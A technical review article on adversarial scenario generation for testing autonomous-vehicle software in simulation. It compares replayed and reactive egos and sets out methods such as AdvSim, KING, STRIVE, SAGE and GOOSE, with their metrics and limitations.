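# Learned adversaries against replayed and reactive driving policies in autonomous-vehicle testing

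## Replayed and reactive vehicles in driving simulation

Software drives an autonomous vehicle, and developers test that software both on public roads and in simulation, where a computer moves a virtual car through virtual traffic. In some simulations, one of the surrounding road users is a learned adversary. An algorithm has chosen this road user's motion, by optimisation or training, to make the car under test crash. Engineers use these adversaries to find dangerous situations that are rare in ordinary driving, and then to repair or retrain the driving software.

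Researchers call the car under test the ego. A replayed ego follows the path that a real car once drove, whatever happens around it. With a reactive ego, the driving software chooses the car's next action at every time step. A replayed ego cannot brake to avoid an adversary, so a crash between them may reveal nothing about the software.

### Why driving logs hold so few crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* that the United States had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, or one per 91 million miles. In *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), NHTSA projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. Milder crashes are more common but still rare. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several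 American cities, estimates that human drivers on the streets it serves have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, 1.61 crashes in which an airbag deploys, and 0.21 that cause serious injury or death.

A driving log records the motion of a sensor-equipped car and the traffic around it. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is one of the collections that researchers use most. *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation* (Ransiek, Reis and colleagues, 2024) lists it as 570 hours of traffic in 103,354 scenes, with positions recorded ten times a second. At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, the recording cars covered about 17,000 miles. Human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate would have an average of 0.06 injury crashes over that distance. The sensors also capture nearby cars, but even twenty times the exposure would raise the expected number to only about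 one.

The same arithmetic makes road testing a slow way to prove safety. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A fleet with no deaths can claim, with 95% confidence, to be at least as safe as the 2025 average only once that chance, calculated at the average rate, has fallen to 5%. This takes $n = \ln 20/\lambda$, or about 272 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that proving safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, which reaches the lower end of that range. But it drove those miles while running a taxi service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer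 could show before releasing a car to the public.

Rarity also slows learning. A neural network improves through repeated estimates of a gradient, the direction in which a small change of its parameters raises its score. The estimate is an average, over n samples of driving, of each sample's contribution X. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, split the samples into critical events B, which make up a share $\rho_B$ of all driving, and ordinary events, whose contributions average out to zero but still scatter around it. They then assume that the contributions are as large, on average, in one group as in the other:

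$$\mathbb{E}[X^2\,\mathbb{1}_B] = \rho_B\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_B$ equals 1 for a critical event and 0 otherwise. Under that assumption, the plain average has at least $1/\rho_B$ times the variance of an average that counts every ordinary sample as zero. If one event in a million is critical, plain training needs at least a million times as many samples for the same precision. The assumption is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still random. Liu and Feng also warn that B should include near misses as well as crashes, because the gradient depends on both the reward for avoiding a crash and the penalty for crashing.

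A simulator lets an engineer raise the share of critical events at will. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, write the task as a search over θ, the parameters of a distribution $p_\theta$ from which scenarios x come:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\,g(F(x))\,\right]$$

F is the driving system and g measures risk, for example by the collision rate. The hard part is choosing g and $p_\theta$. A poor choice produces scenes that any system would handle safely or that would hardly ever happen.

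### From a recording to a test

Ding and colleagues define a scenario by its static surroundings (road shape, signs, traffic lights), the starting state of each moving object, and what each object then does. A log supplies all three, and the adversary usually changes only what one road user does.

In *CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training), Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) loaded 500 scenes with complex interactions from the Waymo dataset into MetaDrive, an open-source simulator. MetaDrive turns steering, throttle and brake commands into a car's motion, and it can move the other vehicles by replay, by rules or by a learned policy.

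Each test by Zhang and colleagues lasts nine seconds. The simulator loads the map and places every vehicle where it stood when the recording began. One car is the ego, and the adversary is the road user that the dataset labels as its "Object of Interest". The first second is kept as recorded, to serve as history. For the remaining eight seconds, or 80 positions at the dataset's sampling rate, the algorithm picks a new track for the adversary based on an estimate of how the ego will drive. Zhang and colleagues let only one vehicle attack because, they argue, most accidents involve two parties. They adjust the other vehicles only to keep them from hitting one another.

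At each step of the drive, the simulator sends the ego's software a description of the surroundings, receives a command, moves the ego accordingly and moves every other vehicle to its next position. The ego has collided with another vehicle if the rectangles representing them overlap.

### The ego's behaviour and the traffic's behaviour

The word "reactive" can describe either the ego or the surrounding traffic. Suo, Wong and colleagues use "reactive re-simulation" in *MIXSIM*, a traffic simulator from the self-driving company Waabi, to mean that the other cars respond to the ego. In the tests of Zhang and colleagues, the ego responds, while most of the cars around it follow fixed paths.

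Ransiek and colleagues define reactive and replayed vehicles in a way that applies to both the ego vehicle and the traffic. A reactive vehicle chooses its action at time $t$ from what it observes at that time, $a_t = f(o_t)$. A replayed vehicle takes its action from a stored trajectory, $a_t = f(T_t)$, regardless of what it observes. With two options for the ego and three for the traffic, there are six kinds of test.

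| Ego | Traffic | What the test can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays | Replays | Whether the simulator reproduces the recorded drive | Any consequence of a driving decision |
| Replays | Reacts | Whether the simulated traffic behaves sensibly around a path that a real car drove | How the ego's software drives |
| Replays | One road user attacks | Whether a path exists that meets the ego's recorded path | Whether the ego would have braked or swerved |
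| Reacts | Replays | How the ego drives while it stays close to the recorded path | What would happen after it leaves that path, since nobody makes room for it |
| Reacts | Reacts | How the ego and the other drivers adapt to each other | Rare dangers, unless the simulation is very long; errors in the traffic model carry over into the result |
| Reacts | One road user attacks | Which attacks the ego fails to escape | Whether any driver could have escaped, and how often the event occurs on real roads |

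Tests with an attacker must also specify how the bystanders behave. Zhang and colleagues keep them close to their logged trajectories. Suo and colleagues have them react, so that a car behind the ego vehicle can brake when the ego brakes.

Testing a reactive ego in replayed traffic calls for particular care, because the setup is common and its results look like evidence about the ego. Ransiek and colleagues describe the problem as simulation drift, in which the ego departs from what the recorded car did and the other vehicles carry on as if it had not. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 test scenes with no adversary. The replayed ego never crashed, since the recorded drives had ended safely. An ego following simple car-following rules crashed in 34 scenes, and one with a learned policy crashed in 14. Some of those crashes must be due to bad driving, and some may be due to replayed cars that could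 not react to the ego. The published totals combine the two. An attack on the rule-based ego therefore starts from a baseline of 34%, and attributing every crash to the adversary overstates its effect.

Suo and colleagues compared replayed and reactive traffic in 200 highway scenes whose original traffic was also simulated. The reactive traffic came from MIXSIM, a learned model that keeps each driver's original route but lets the driver respond along it. In one test, the ego braked and then followed its lane, in situations the other drivers could reasonably have handled. Under replay, 2.92% of vehicles collided, compared with 1.28% under MIXSIM. When the ego used an aggressive planner, the rates were 2.01% under replay and 1.42% under MIXSIM.

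Reactive traffic does not always do better than replay. When the researchers trained the other drivers to copy human actions one step at a time, 4.70% of vehicles collided around the braking ego, a higher rate than with replay. According to Ransiek and colleagues, rule-based vehicles are too accommodating and often stop to avoid a collision, whereas replayed vehicles make real drivers look more aggressive than they are. A cautious ego can therefore look bad in replayed traffic, and a pushy one can look good among rule-based cars.

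### The usual egos

The replayed ego vehicle needs no software beyond a file reader. It takes little compute and behaves identically in every run, and its whole trajectory is available to an adversary in advance.

The standard rule-based ego is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) introduced it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. The model sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, the bumper-to-bumper gap s to the car in front, and the approach rate Δv, which is the car's speed minus that of the car in front.

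$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The other symbols are settings that the user chooses:

- $a$ is the maximum acceleration and $b$ the comfortable braking deceleration.
- $v_0$ is the speed the driver wants on an empty road.
- $\delta$ controls how acceleration fades as the car nears $v_0$; Treiber and colleagues use 4.
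- $s_0$ is the gap the driver keeps in standing traffic.
- $T$ is the time gap the driver keeps to the car in front when moving.

The quantity $s^*$ is the gap the driver wants at that moment. On an empty road the actual gap $s$ is very large, so the last term in the brackets is nearly zero and the car accelerates towards $v_0$. When $s$ shrinks below $s^*$, that term exceeds 1 and the car brakes.

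A car approaching a standing obstacle needs a deceleration of at least $b_k = v^2/(2s)$ to stop in time. If the terms $s_0$ and $vT$ are small enough to leave out, the model brakes at $b_k^2/b$. With $b$ set to 2 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 1.1 m/s² when it is 100 metres from the obstacle but brakes at only 0.6. If it is still travelling at 15 m/s at 30 metres, it needs 3.75 m/s² and brakes at 7.0. The model therefore brakes less than necessary at long distances and more than necessary at short ones. This brings the situation back under control, which is why Treiber and colleagues describe the model as collision-free.

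That guarantee holds for a single lane of cars that each follow the one ahead. At a gap of 20 metres, the same formula requires braking at 15.8 m/s², far more than tyres can deliver on dry asphalt, and a car that cuts in sharply can create such a gap instantly. The formula also has no steering and no term for a car crossing from the side. Researchers who use it to drive the ego vehicle must add a path for it to follow. Suo and colleagues use it for simulated traffic and pair it with MOBIL, a rule for choosing lanes. Unlike a human driver, the model has no reaction time, because its acceleration depends on the gap and speeds at the same instant.

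A third type of ego runs a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect reward. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the network receives the car's steering, heading and speed, the distance and direction to the next two checkpoints on its route, and readings from 72 simulated laser beams with a 50-metre range. It returns two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. The reward at each step is the distance gained along the lane, with a penalty of 1 for hitting a vehicle and 10 for leaving the road.

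Those reward weights shape how the ego behaves. If distance is in metres, the direct penalty for a collision equals the reward for one metre of progress, and the policy also loses whatever progress it would have made had the collision not ended the drive. The direct penalty for running off the road is ten times as large. An ego trained with different weights might well yield where this one does not, so a crash can result from the reward as much as from the network.

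Commercial driving systems are often modular, and many include a planner. Ding and colleagues divide such a system into perception, which locates surrounding objects; planning, which produces a feasible trajectory from predictions of what those objects will do; and control, which steers the car along that trajectory. A planner-based ego counts as reactive only if the simulator carries out the plan and then requests a new one as the scene changes. Suo and colleagues point out that much industrial testing instead runs the planner on a recorded scene, where the car cannot execute its plan. The ego is then still replayed in effect, even though the full driving software is running.

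### Attack success rate and route completion

The usual score for an adversary is its attack success rate, the share of test scenes in which the ego crashes:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{scenes in which the ego crashes}}{\text{scenes tested}}$$

A collision rate always describes one adversary tested against one ego policy, and papers calculate it differently. In their comparison of methods, Zhang and colleagues calculate it across 100 scenes, with one prepared attack per scene. Suo and colleagues calculate it across 400 candidate attackers, trying up to 75 variations for each and stopping at the first crash. More attempts raise the rate for the same adversary, so rates from different papers can rarely be compared directly. Small test sets also add noise. With 100 scenes, a measured rate of 34% has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points at 95% confidence.

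When the ego is being evaluated, the same ratio is called the crash rate, and lower is better. An ego can get a low crash rate by hardly moving, so Zhang and colleagues also report route completion, the fraction of the planned route that the ego covers before the drive ends. A car that waits at the kerb for nine seconds scores close to zero on route completion. In replayed traffic it may also crash, because a recorded car whose path runs through its position will drive into it.

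## Attacks computed before the drive begins

A precomputed attack is a list of positions for the adversary, one per time step, which the simulator plays back while the ego drives. The search for these positions may run the ego many times and so account for its reactions. Once the test starts, however, the adversary follows the same path whatever the ego does.

A search over arbitrary positions would soon produce cars that slide sideways or jump across the road. Several methods therefore search over driving commands and compute the positions with the kinematic bicycle model, a formula that treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. For a car at position (x, y) with heading ψ, speed v, steering angle φ and acceleration a, its simplest form is

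$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t\cos\psi_t\,\Delta t, \quad y_{t+1} = y_t + v_t\sin\psi_t\,\Delta t$$

$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \frac{v_t}{L}\tan\varphi_t\,\Delta t, \quad v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t$$

where L is the distance between the axles and Δt the time step. The turning term contains v, so a stationary car cannot rotate. The formula knows nothing of tyre grip, so it needs limits on steering and acceleration to rule out impossible manoeuvres.

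### Trial and error against a full driving stack

A driving stack is all the software that turns sensor data into the car's planned path. Engineers often can't compute gradients through it. When they can't, they can use black-box search, in which they try an attack, run the stack, score the result, and use the scores so far to choose the next attack. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to stacks that read LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams.

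If an attack moves a bus two metres to the left, the recorded laser scan still shows the bus in its old place. AdvSim therefore removes the laser points that fell on the bus, fills the gap with points computed from a 3D model of the background, adds points for the bus at its new position, and deletes the points that the bus would now hide. It changes only the affected part of the scan, which saves time.

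In each trial, AdvSim's search alters the adversary's starting state and its acceleration and steering over time. A bicycle model turns these into a path, which AdvSim replaces with the nearest one in a set of feasible paths sampled beforehand. The driving stack then receives one second of edited LiDAR and returns a plan for the next five seconds. The score rises when the plan leads to a collision and when it strays from the path the human driver took. An optional term rewards hard braking and lane violations.

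The feasible set excludes every path that would hit the ego on its recorded path, so a replayed ego would never collide with the adversary in these tests. A crash can happen only if the stack drives differently from the human or the planned path runs into a bystander.

Wang and colleagues used AdvSim to attack four systems on 409 recorded scenes. The attacks raised the collision rate from 8.5% to 32.0% for a planner called P3, and from 14.5% to 42.2% for one called NMP. Part of the harm came from worse perception, as NMP's average precision at detecting vehicles fell from 81.7% to 72.7%. In one scene, AdvSim changed the motion of a bus, and the ego vehicle hit a pedestrian crossing nearby. Attacking a planner that receives every road user's true position could not reveal a detection failure.

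The choice of search algorithm mattered a great deal. Bayesian optimisation, which picks each trial using a statistical model fitted to past scores, reached a 28.5% collision rate against P3 with 75 trials, while a genetic algorithm reached 23.3% with 1,600. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of search variables and to scores that jump abruptly as the attack changes, which makes gradients hard to estimate from trials. Adding attackers did not help much. The collision rate was 32.0% with one, 33.5% with two and 26.9% with five, perhaps because few combinations of sampled paths were plausible together.

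Attacks were also less effective against a stack other than the one they were computed for. A third planner, PLT, collided in 12.1% of unmodified scenes, 14.5% of scenes with attacks computed against NMP, and 31.6% of scenes when the search targeted PLT directly. Much of what AdvSim finds is therefore specific to the stack it queried.

The main weakness is that the stack plans only once and the ego follows that plan for all five seconds, so the stack does not count as reactive. Some of these collisions would probably disappear if the stack could replan, but the published figures do not separate those collisions from the rest.

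### Following a gradient through the car's motion

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, let the ego react throughout the search. They start with an uneventful scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and optimise the steering and acceleration of each adversary at each of 80 time steps. With four adversaries, this means 640 numbers. The search tries to make the following cost as small as possible:

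$$\mathcal{C} = \min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} D(s^0_t, s^i_t) + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{col}} + \gamma\,\phi_{\text{road}}$$

D is the distance between the ego, in state s⁰, and adversary i, so the first term pulls the closest adversary towards the ego. The term $\phi_{\text{col}}$ keeps the adversaries from hitting one another, $\phi_{\text{road}}$ keeps them on the road, and λ and γ weight these two terms.

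By the chain rule, the gradient of this distance with respect to the commands θ has two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}D}{\mathrm{d}\theta} = \frac{\partial D}{\partial s^i}\,\frac{\mathrm{d}s^i}{\mathrm{d}\theta} + \frac{\partial D}{\partial s^0}\,\frac{\mathrm{d}s^0}{\mathrm{d}\theta}$$

The term with $s^i$ describes how the adversary's motion changes the distance, and computing it requires only the bicycle model. The term with $s^0$ describes how the ego's reaction changes the distance. Computing it would require differentiating the ego's neural network and the program that renders its sensor images. KING leaves this term out but still runs the ego again after each update, so the next gradient starts from the ego's new path.

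Hanselmann and colleagues attacked an ego policy trained to imitate an expert driver and given an accurate overhead map of the traffic. They used 80 routes, each with one, two or four adversaries, and allowed 180 seconds of computing per route on one graphics processor. KING caused a collision in 82.5% of the scenes, compared with 68.3% for the best black-box method, an evolutionary search. Keeping both parts of the gradient lowered KING's rate to 75.8%, because each step took 3.27 seconds instead of 1.90 and fewer steps fit in the time limit.

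Random search reached 66.7%, so this ego was easy to hit, and the gradient's advantage came from the remaining third of the scenes. The result may not carry over to better drivers. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the omitted term will matter more as egos become harder to attack. An ego that brakes early changes the distance through its own motion, and KING's gradient omits this effect.

KING has to run the driving policy repeatedly, but it needs derivatives only for the adversary's motion, and the bicycle model supplies those. Hanselmann and colleagues showed this with TransFuser, a network that drives from camera images and LiDAR. CARLA's graphics engine, which produces those images, is not differentiable, yet TransFuser still collided in at least 80% of the four-adversary scenes. Zhang and colleagues are therefore only half right to object that KING needs to run the policy and to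 differentiate the simulated world, which may be impossible for some learned systems.

KING's cost function does not account for how people drive. An adversary that stays on the road and avoids the other adversaries is not penalized for stopping abruptly in the middle of a junction. Hanselmann and colleagues accept this because they want long-tail scenes and do not claim that all of them are likely.

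### Keeping the attack close to human driving

A traffic prior can fill that gap by penalizing unusual motion. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, by Rempe, Philion and colleagues, presents STRIVE, a method that searches inside such a model. Its neural network was trained on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The network represents each vehicle's possible future as a short list of numbers called a latent vector, z.

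One part of the network takes the map and the last two seconds of traffic and outputs a probability distribution over z for each vehicle. The decoder turns all the vehicles' z vectors into six seconds of motion, working step by step so that the vehicles respond to one another. It passes each acceleration through the bicycle model, so any choice of z gives physically possible motion. The probability of z measures how ordinary that motion is.

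STRIVE changes the other vehicles' latent vectors by gradient descent until a vehicle hits the ego. The planner that drives the ego is a black box, so the gradient cannot pass through it. STRIVE therefore gives the ego a latent vector too and adjusts it to match the decoded path to the one the planner drives. The gradient passes through this differentiable copy instead, while the real planner drives again at every step of the search. For a rule-based planner, the copy's path ended up 1.23 metres from the real one on average, less than a third of the car's length.

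Nobody picks the adversary in advance. The search weights each vehicle i at each time t by how close it is to the ego's copy $\hat y$:

$$\delta_{it} = \frac{e^{-\lVert y^i_t-\hat y_t\rVert}}{\sum_{j,k} e^{-\lVert y^j_k-\hat y_k\rVert}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{i,t}\delta_{it}\,\lVert y^i_t-\hat y_t\rVert^2$$

The nearest vehicle gets most of the weight, so it receives the strongest pull. The same weights scale the traffic prior, which applies to vehicle $i$ in proportion to $\gamma_i = 1-\sum_t\delta_{it}$, a value close to zero for a vehicle about to collide. Rempe and colleagues weakened the prior in this way because the recorded drives contain no collisions, and a strong prior made it hard to cause one. The prior therefore keeps the bystanders driving normally but only weakly constrains the attacker, whose behaviour most needs to be believable.

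Even so, the traffic model helps. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a method they built that optimises one chosen car's acceleration through the bicycle model alone, using each to attack a replayed ego. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, STRIVE's adversary accelerated at 0.98 m/s² on average and touched undrivable ground in 10.8% of cases, compared with 2.00 m/s² and 16.5% for the other method. STRIVE's attacks were also far more probable under the traffic model, but this is weaker evidence because STRIVE used that model to guide its search.

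STRIVE gives the planner the true positions of all vehicles, so it cannot find perception failures. It covers only crashes between vehicles, and every scene starts from an existing recording. Some of the crashes may be impossible for any driver to avoid, so Rempe and colleagues run a further optimisation to discard those.

### Aggression as a setting

All these methods trade aggression against realism, mostly through weights that their designers fix by hand. More weight on the prior makes the driving more realistic but produces fewer crashes. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) designed SAGE, described in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, so that an engineer could choose the balance after training. SAGE starts from DenseTNT, a network that forecasts a vehicle's motion from the map and one second of history. CAT uses the same network, but leaves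 it unchanged and picks the forecast most likely to hit the ego's expected path.

SAGE scores each path for aggression and for realism. A path that collides with the ego at step t out of T scores 10(1 − t/T) for aggression, so a crash a quarter of the way through scores 7.5. A path that misses scores $e^{-0.2d}$, where d is the smallest distance between the two cars in metres. The realism penalty has a kinematic part, which grows when acceleration exceeds 7 m/s², sideways acceleration exceeds 6 m/s² or the car turns too quickly. It also has a behavioural part, which penalises turning through more than half a circle and rotating while barely moving.

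Nie and colleagues argue that a path through a building is invalid, however aggressive it is. They therefore label a path infeasible if the car touches a road boundary or hits a nearly stationary vehicle, and they keep this label out of the score.

For each scene, the network proposes 32 paths, and SAGE forms pairs of a preferred path $\tau^w$ and a rejected path $\tau^l$. Any feasible path beats any infeasible one. Between two feasible paths, the higher score wins if it leads by more than 0.2. The training then minimises a loss adapted from a technique for tuning language models to human preferences:

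$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the network under training gives a path, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original network's probability, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the training. The loss falls when training raises the preferred path's probability by a larger factor than the rejected one's.

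Nie and colleagues train two experts this way, both from the same starting network. One gives aggression a weight of 0.9 and realism 0.1, and the other reverses them. At test time, SAGE averages the parameters of the two networks:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

The mixed network generates paths, and SAGE picks the one that best matches the balance the engineer asked for, without further training.

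It is not obvious that averaging two neural networks should work, but Nie and colleagues give an argument from a simplified case. They assume that the aggression reward and the realism reward each fall with the squared distance from their own best parameters, and at the same rate. The best parameters for a mixture that gives aggression a weight μ are then the same mixture of the two optima. The experts lie on the line between those optima at μ = 0.9 and μ = 0.1, so averaging them with λ = (μ − 0.1)/0.8 gives the exact optimum for any balance in between. Real networks' rewards are not this simple, and the general proof assumes well-behaved rewards near the experts. The experiments give better support, since the mixed networks scored at least as well as a straight line between the two experts' scores.

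The table compares SAGE with CAT against a replayed ego, on scenes from the Waymo dataset. Lower penalties are better.

| Method | Attack success rate | Behavioural penalty | Kinematic penalty | Penalty for hitting objects | Penalty for crossing solid lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 94.85% | 8.94 | 3.14 | 2.47 | 9.08 |
| SAGE, aggression weight 0 | 16.26% | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, aggression weight 0.5 | 50.41% | 0.48 | 2.06 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
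| SAGE, aggression weight 1 | 76.15% | 1.43 | 2.48 | 0.73 | 1.08 |

As SAGE's aggression setting rises from 0 to 0.5, its attack success rate triples, while its behavioural penalty rises by only 0.15. From 0.5 to 1, the success rate rises another 26 percentage points and the penalty triples. CAT has a higher success rate still, but its behavioural penalty is six times that of SAGE at full aggression, and Nie and colleagues report that some of its vehicles spin on the spot. The scoring gives a 50-point penalty for crossing a solid line. If that penalty applies only once per scene, CAT's adversary crossed a line in about 18% of scenes and SAGE's in about 2%.

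SAGE's lead over CAT may be smaller than it looks. Nie and colleagues trained SAGE to lower the same realism penalties they used to compare the two methods. They also trained the experts and generated the attacks on the same 370 scenes, so the results do not cover unfamiliar roads. SAGE was not trained to reduce the gap between the attacks' accelerations and those in the recordings, and on that measure CAT did better, at 1.56 against 2.10 for SAGE at full aggression. Nie and colleagues interpret SAGE's larger gap as a sign of rare but coherent driving, but it could equally mean that the penalties miss some kinds of unnatural driving.

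The hard map condition also contributes less than its prominence suggests, because most of the benefit came from including the map in some form. When Nie and colleagues removed the map from training altogether, the line-crossing penalty rose from SAGE's 1.08 to 11.65. When they replaced the hard condition with an ordinary weighted penalty, it rose only to 1.49, and the attack success rate was slightly higher than SAGE's, at 78.05%.

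Nie and colleagues ran their own version of KING in the same tests. Its adversaries' speeds were much further from recorded speeds than any other method's, with a gap of 255.5 compared with 7.2 for CAT. Because their version used a different simulator and objective from the original, this result is weak evidence about KING as published, but it suggests that a search without a traffic prior depends heavily on its tuning.

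### What each method needs and how long it takes

All four methods can treat the ego's software as a black box, but they differ in how often they must run it and in what input the ego receives.

| Method | What it needs from the ego | What else it needs | What it can test | Computing time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | A plan for each trial, 75 with the best search | Recorded LiDAR and a program to edit it | Full LiDAR stacks, modular or learned | About 3.6 minutes |
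| KING | A complete drive at every step of the search | A simulator that can run the ego; derivatives of the adversary's motion only | Planners that receive true positions; networks that drive from camera and LiDAR | Up to 3 minutes |
| STRIVE | A complete drive at every step of the search | A differentiable traffic model trained on recorded drives | Planners, rule-based or learned, that receive true positions | 6–7 minutes with ten vehicles and a rule-based planner |
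| SAGE | One recorded drive per scene | A motion forecaster trained on recorded drives, and the two experts | Any policy that can drive in the simulator | Not reported |

The times come from different hardware, egos and scene lengths, so they can only be compared roughly. Hanselmann and colleagues set KING's three minutes as a limit, and half of their scenes produced a collision after about eight seconds of computing. AdvSim's figure is converted from a published 0.06 GPU hours, which appears to be for one scene, and includes the time spent editing LiDAR and running the whole stack.

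When the ego could react, Rempe and colleagues' bicycle-model comparison was about 40 times slower than STRIVE, taking several hours per scene. They had to estimate the planner's response by rerunning the planner for many small changes to the attack. KING's results suggest they could have skipped much of that work by leaving the response out of the gradient, at least against an ego that is easy to hit.

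A few minutes per scene is practical for a test set of several hundred scenes, but it is a serious obstacle in training, where an ego may drive millions of scenes. At six minutes each, a million attacks would take more than eleven years on one machine. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to STRIVE. SAGE does most of its computation while training the two experts, after which a new attack takes little more than a forecast and a ranking of the candidates.

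SAGE first lets the ego drive the unmodified scene, records its path, and plans the attack against that recording. This works against a replayed ego, which follows the same path whatever the adversary does. But a reactive ego may brake as soon as the adversary moves towards it, and the adversary's precomputed path cannot adjust.

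## Adversaries that respond during the drive

Suppose an adversary's precomputed path crosses the ego's lane after four seconds, 40 metres ahead of where the ego started. The path assumes that the ego keeps driving at 10 m/s. If the ego starts braking gently after one second, at 2 m/s², it has covered only 31 metres when the adversary arrives, so the adversary passes nine metres in front of it.

An acting adversary could slow down too. Like a reactive ego, it receives an observation $o_t$ at each time step t, and its policy π returns an action $a_t$, such as an acceleration and a steering angle. During training, a formula also gives the adversary a reward $r_t$, typically higher the closer it comes to causing a crash. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

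$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where γ, a number just below 1, makes early rewards count for more. Once training ends, the policy needs only the observations.

If the ego and the rest of the traffic always respond to the same inputs in the same way, replaying the path an acting adversary drove reproduces the crash, so a precomputed attack could cause any crash that an acting adversary can. The trained policy needs only one drive, whereas a search over paths may have to run the ego dozens of times. The policy can also cope with an ego that behaves differently on the next run.

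### Learning from whole drives

An adversary trained with reinforcement learning does not necessarily react during the drive. *GOOSE* (Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning, but each step of its learning problem is a complete ten-second drive. The adversary's path is a smooth curve defined by five control points. After each drive, a neural network takes the motion of every vehicle from start to finish as input, shifts the control points along or across the lane, and changes how strongly each one pulls on the curve. The simulator runs the ego against the edited path, and the network learns how to correct attacks that miss. The adversary cannot respond during a drive, so GOOSE still produces precomputed attacks.

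An engineer defines GOOSE's goal as a list of conditions. For an adversary that brakes in front of the ego, these are a distance of zero between the two cars, acceleration or braking of at most 8 m/s², and steering of at most 0.7 radians. The network receives a reward of −1 after each drive that fails to meet all the conditions. A drive that meets them earns 0 and ends the attempt.

A reward like this is hard to learn from because a near miss scores the same as a wide one. Ransiek and colleagues tried it on three manoeuvres from the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping: braking ahead of the ego, cutting in, and leaving the lane late to expose another car. A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, failed on all three. A refined version called DroQ succeeded in some training runs but not others. GOOSE adds hindsight experience replay to DroQ. This technique relabels a failed attempt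 as a success at whatever result it reached, so training can also use failures. With it, training succeeded quickly and varied little between runs.

In the late lane change, the adversary swerves out of the lane without touching the ego, and 2.9 seconds into the drive the ego hits the car that had been in front of the adversary.

*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also repairs attacks between drives. The system first picks a type of collision, the one vehicle that should cause it, and up to two supporting vehicles that take away the ego's room to escape but must not hit it. If a reactive ego avoids the attack, the system uses the ego's recorded response to re-rank the candidate paths and adjust the final approach. The repair raised the attack success rate by 8.0 percentage points against an IDM ego, and by 7.2 and 14.0 points against two other controllers, called Cruise and Expert.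 It works as long as the ego responds to the new path much as it did to the old one.

### What the reward encourages

Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, trained an adversary that does act at every step. The ego and all the other cars follow IDM for speed and MOBIL for lane changes, with settings fitted to recorded traffic. The adversary observes ten numbers describing its position, speed and steering relative to the ego, and chooses an acceleration and a steering angle. Its reward is

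$$r_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{d_0 - d_t}{d_0}, -1, 1\right) + c_t + 0.02\;\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{25 - \text{KL}_t}{25}, 0, 1\right)$$

The clip function keeps a value within the stated limits. The first term grows as the distance to the ego shrinks from its starting value $d_0$ to $d_t$. The collision term $c_t$ is 1 if the adversary hits the ego, −1 if it hits another vehicle, and 0 otherwise. $\text{KL}_t$ measures how much the adversary's choice of actions differs from that of a network trained to drive like a human. The last term matters even at 0.02, because the adversary receives it at every step but receives the collision bonus only on impact.

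The imitating network is trained against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the imitating network's driving from recorded driving. The imitating network's reward rises when the discriminator misclassifies its driving.

Training a policy against a discriminator does not always converge. When Hao and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy, the discriminator eventually could not distinguish the imitation from the driving it was modelled on. With two other algorithms, A2C and DDPG, the discriminator kept improving, so the imitation never became convincing.

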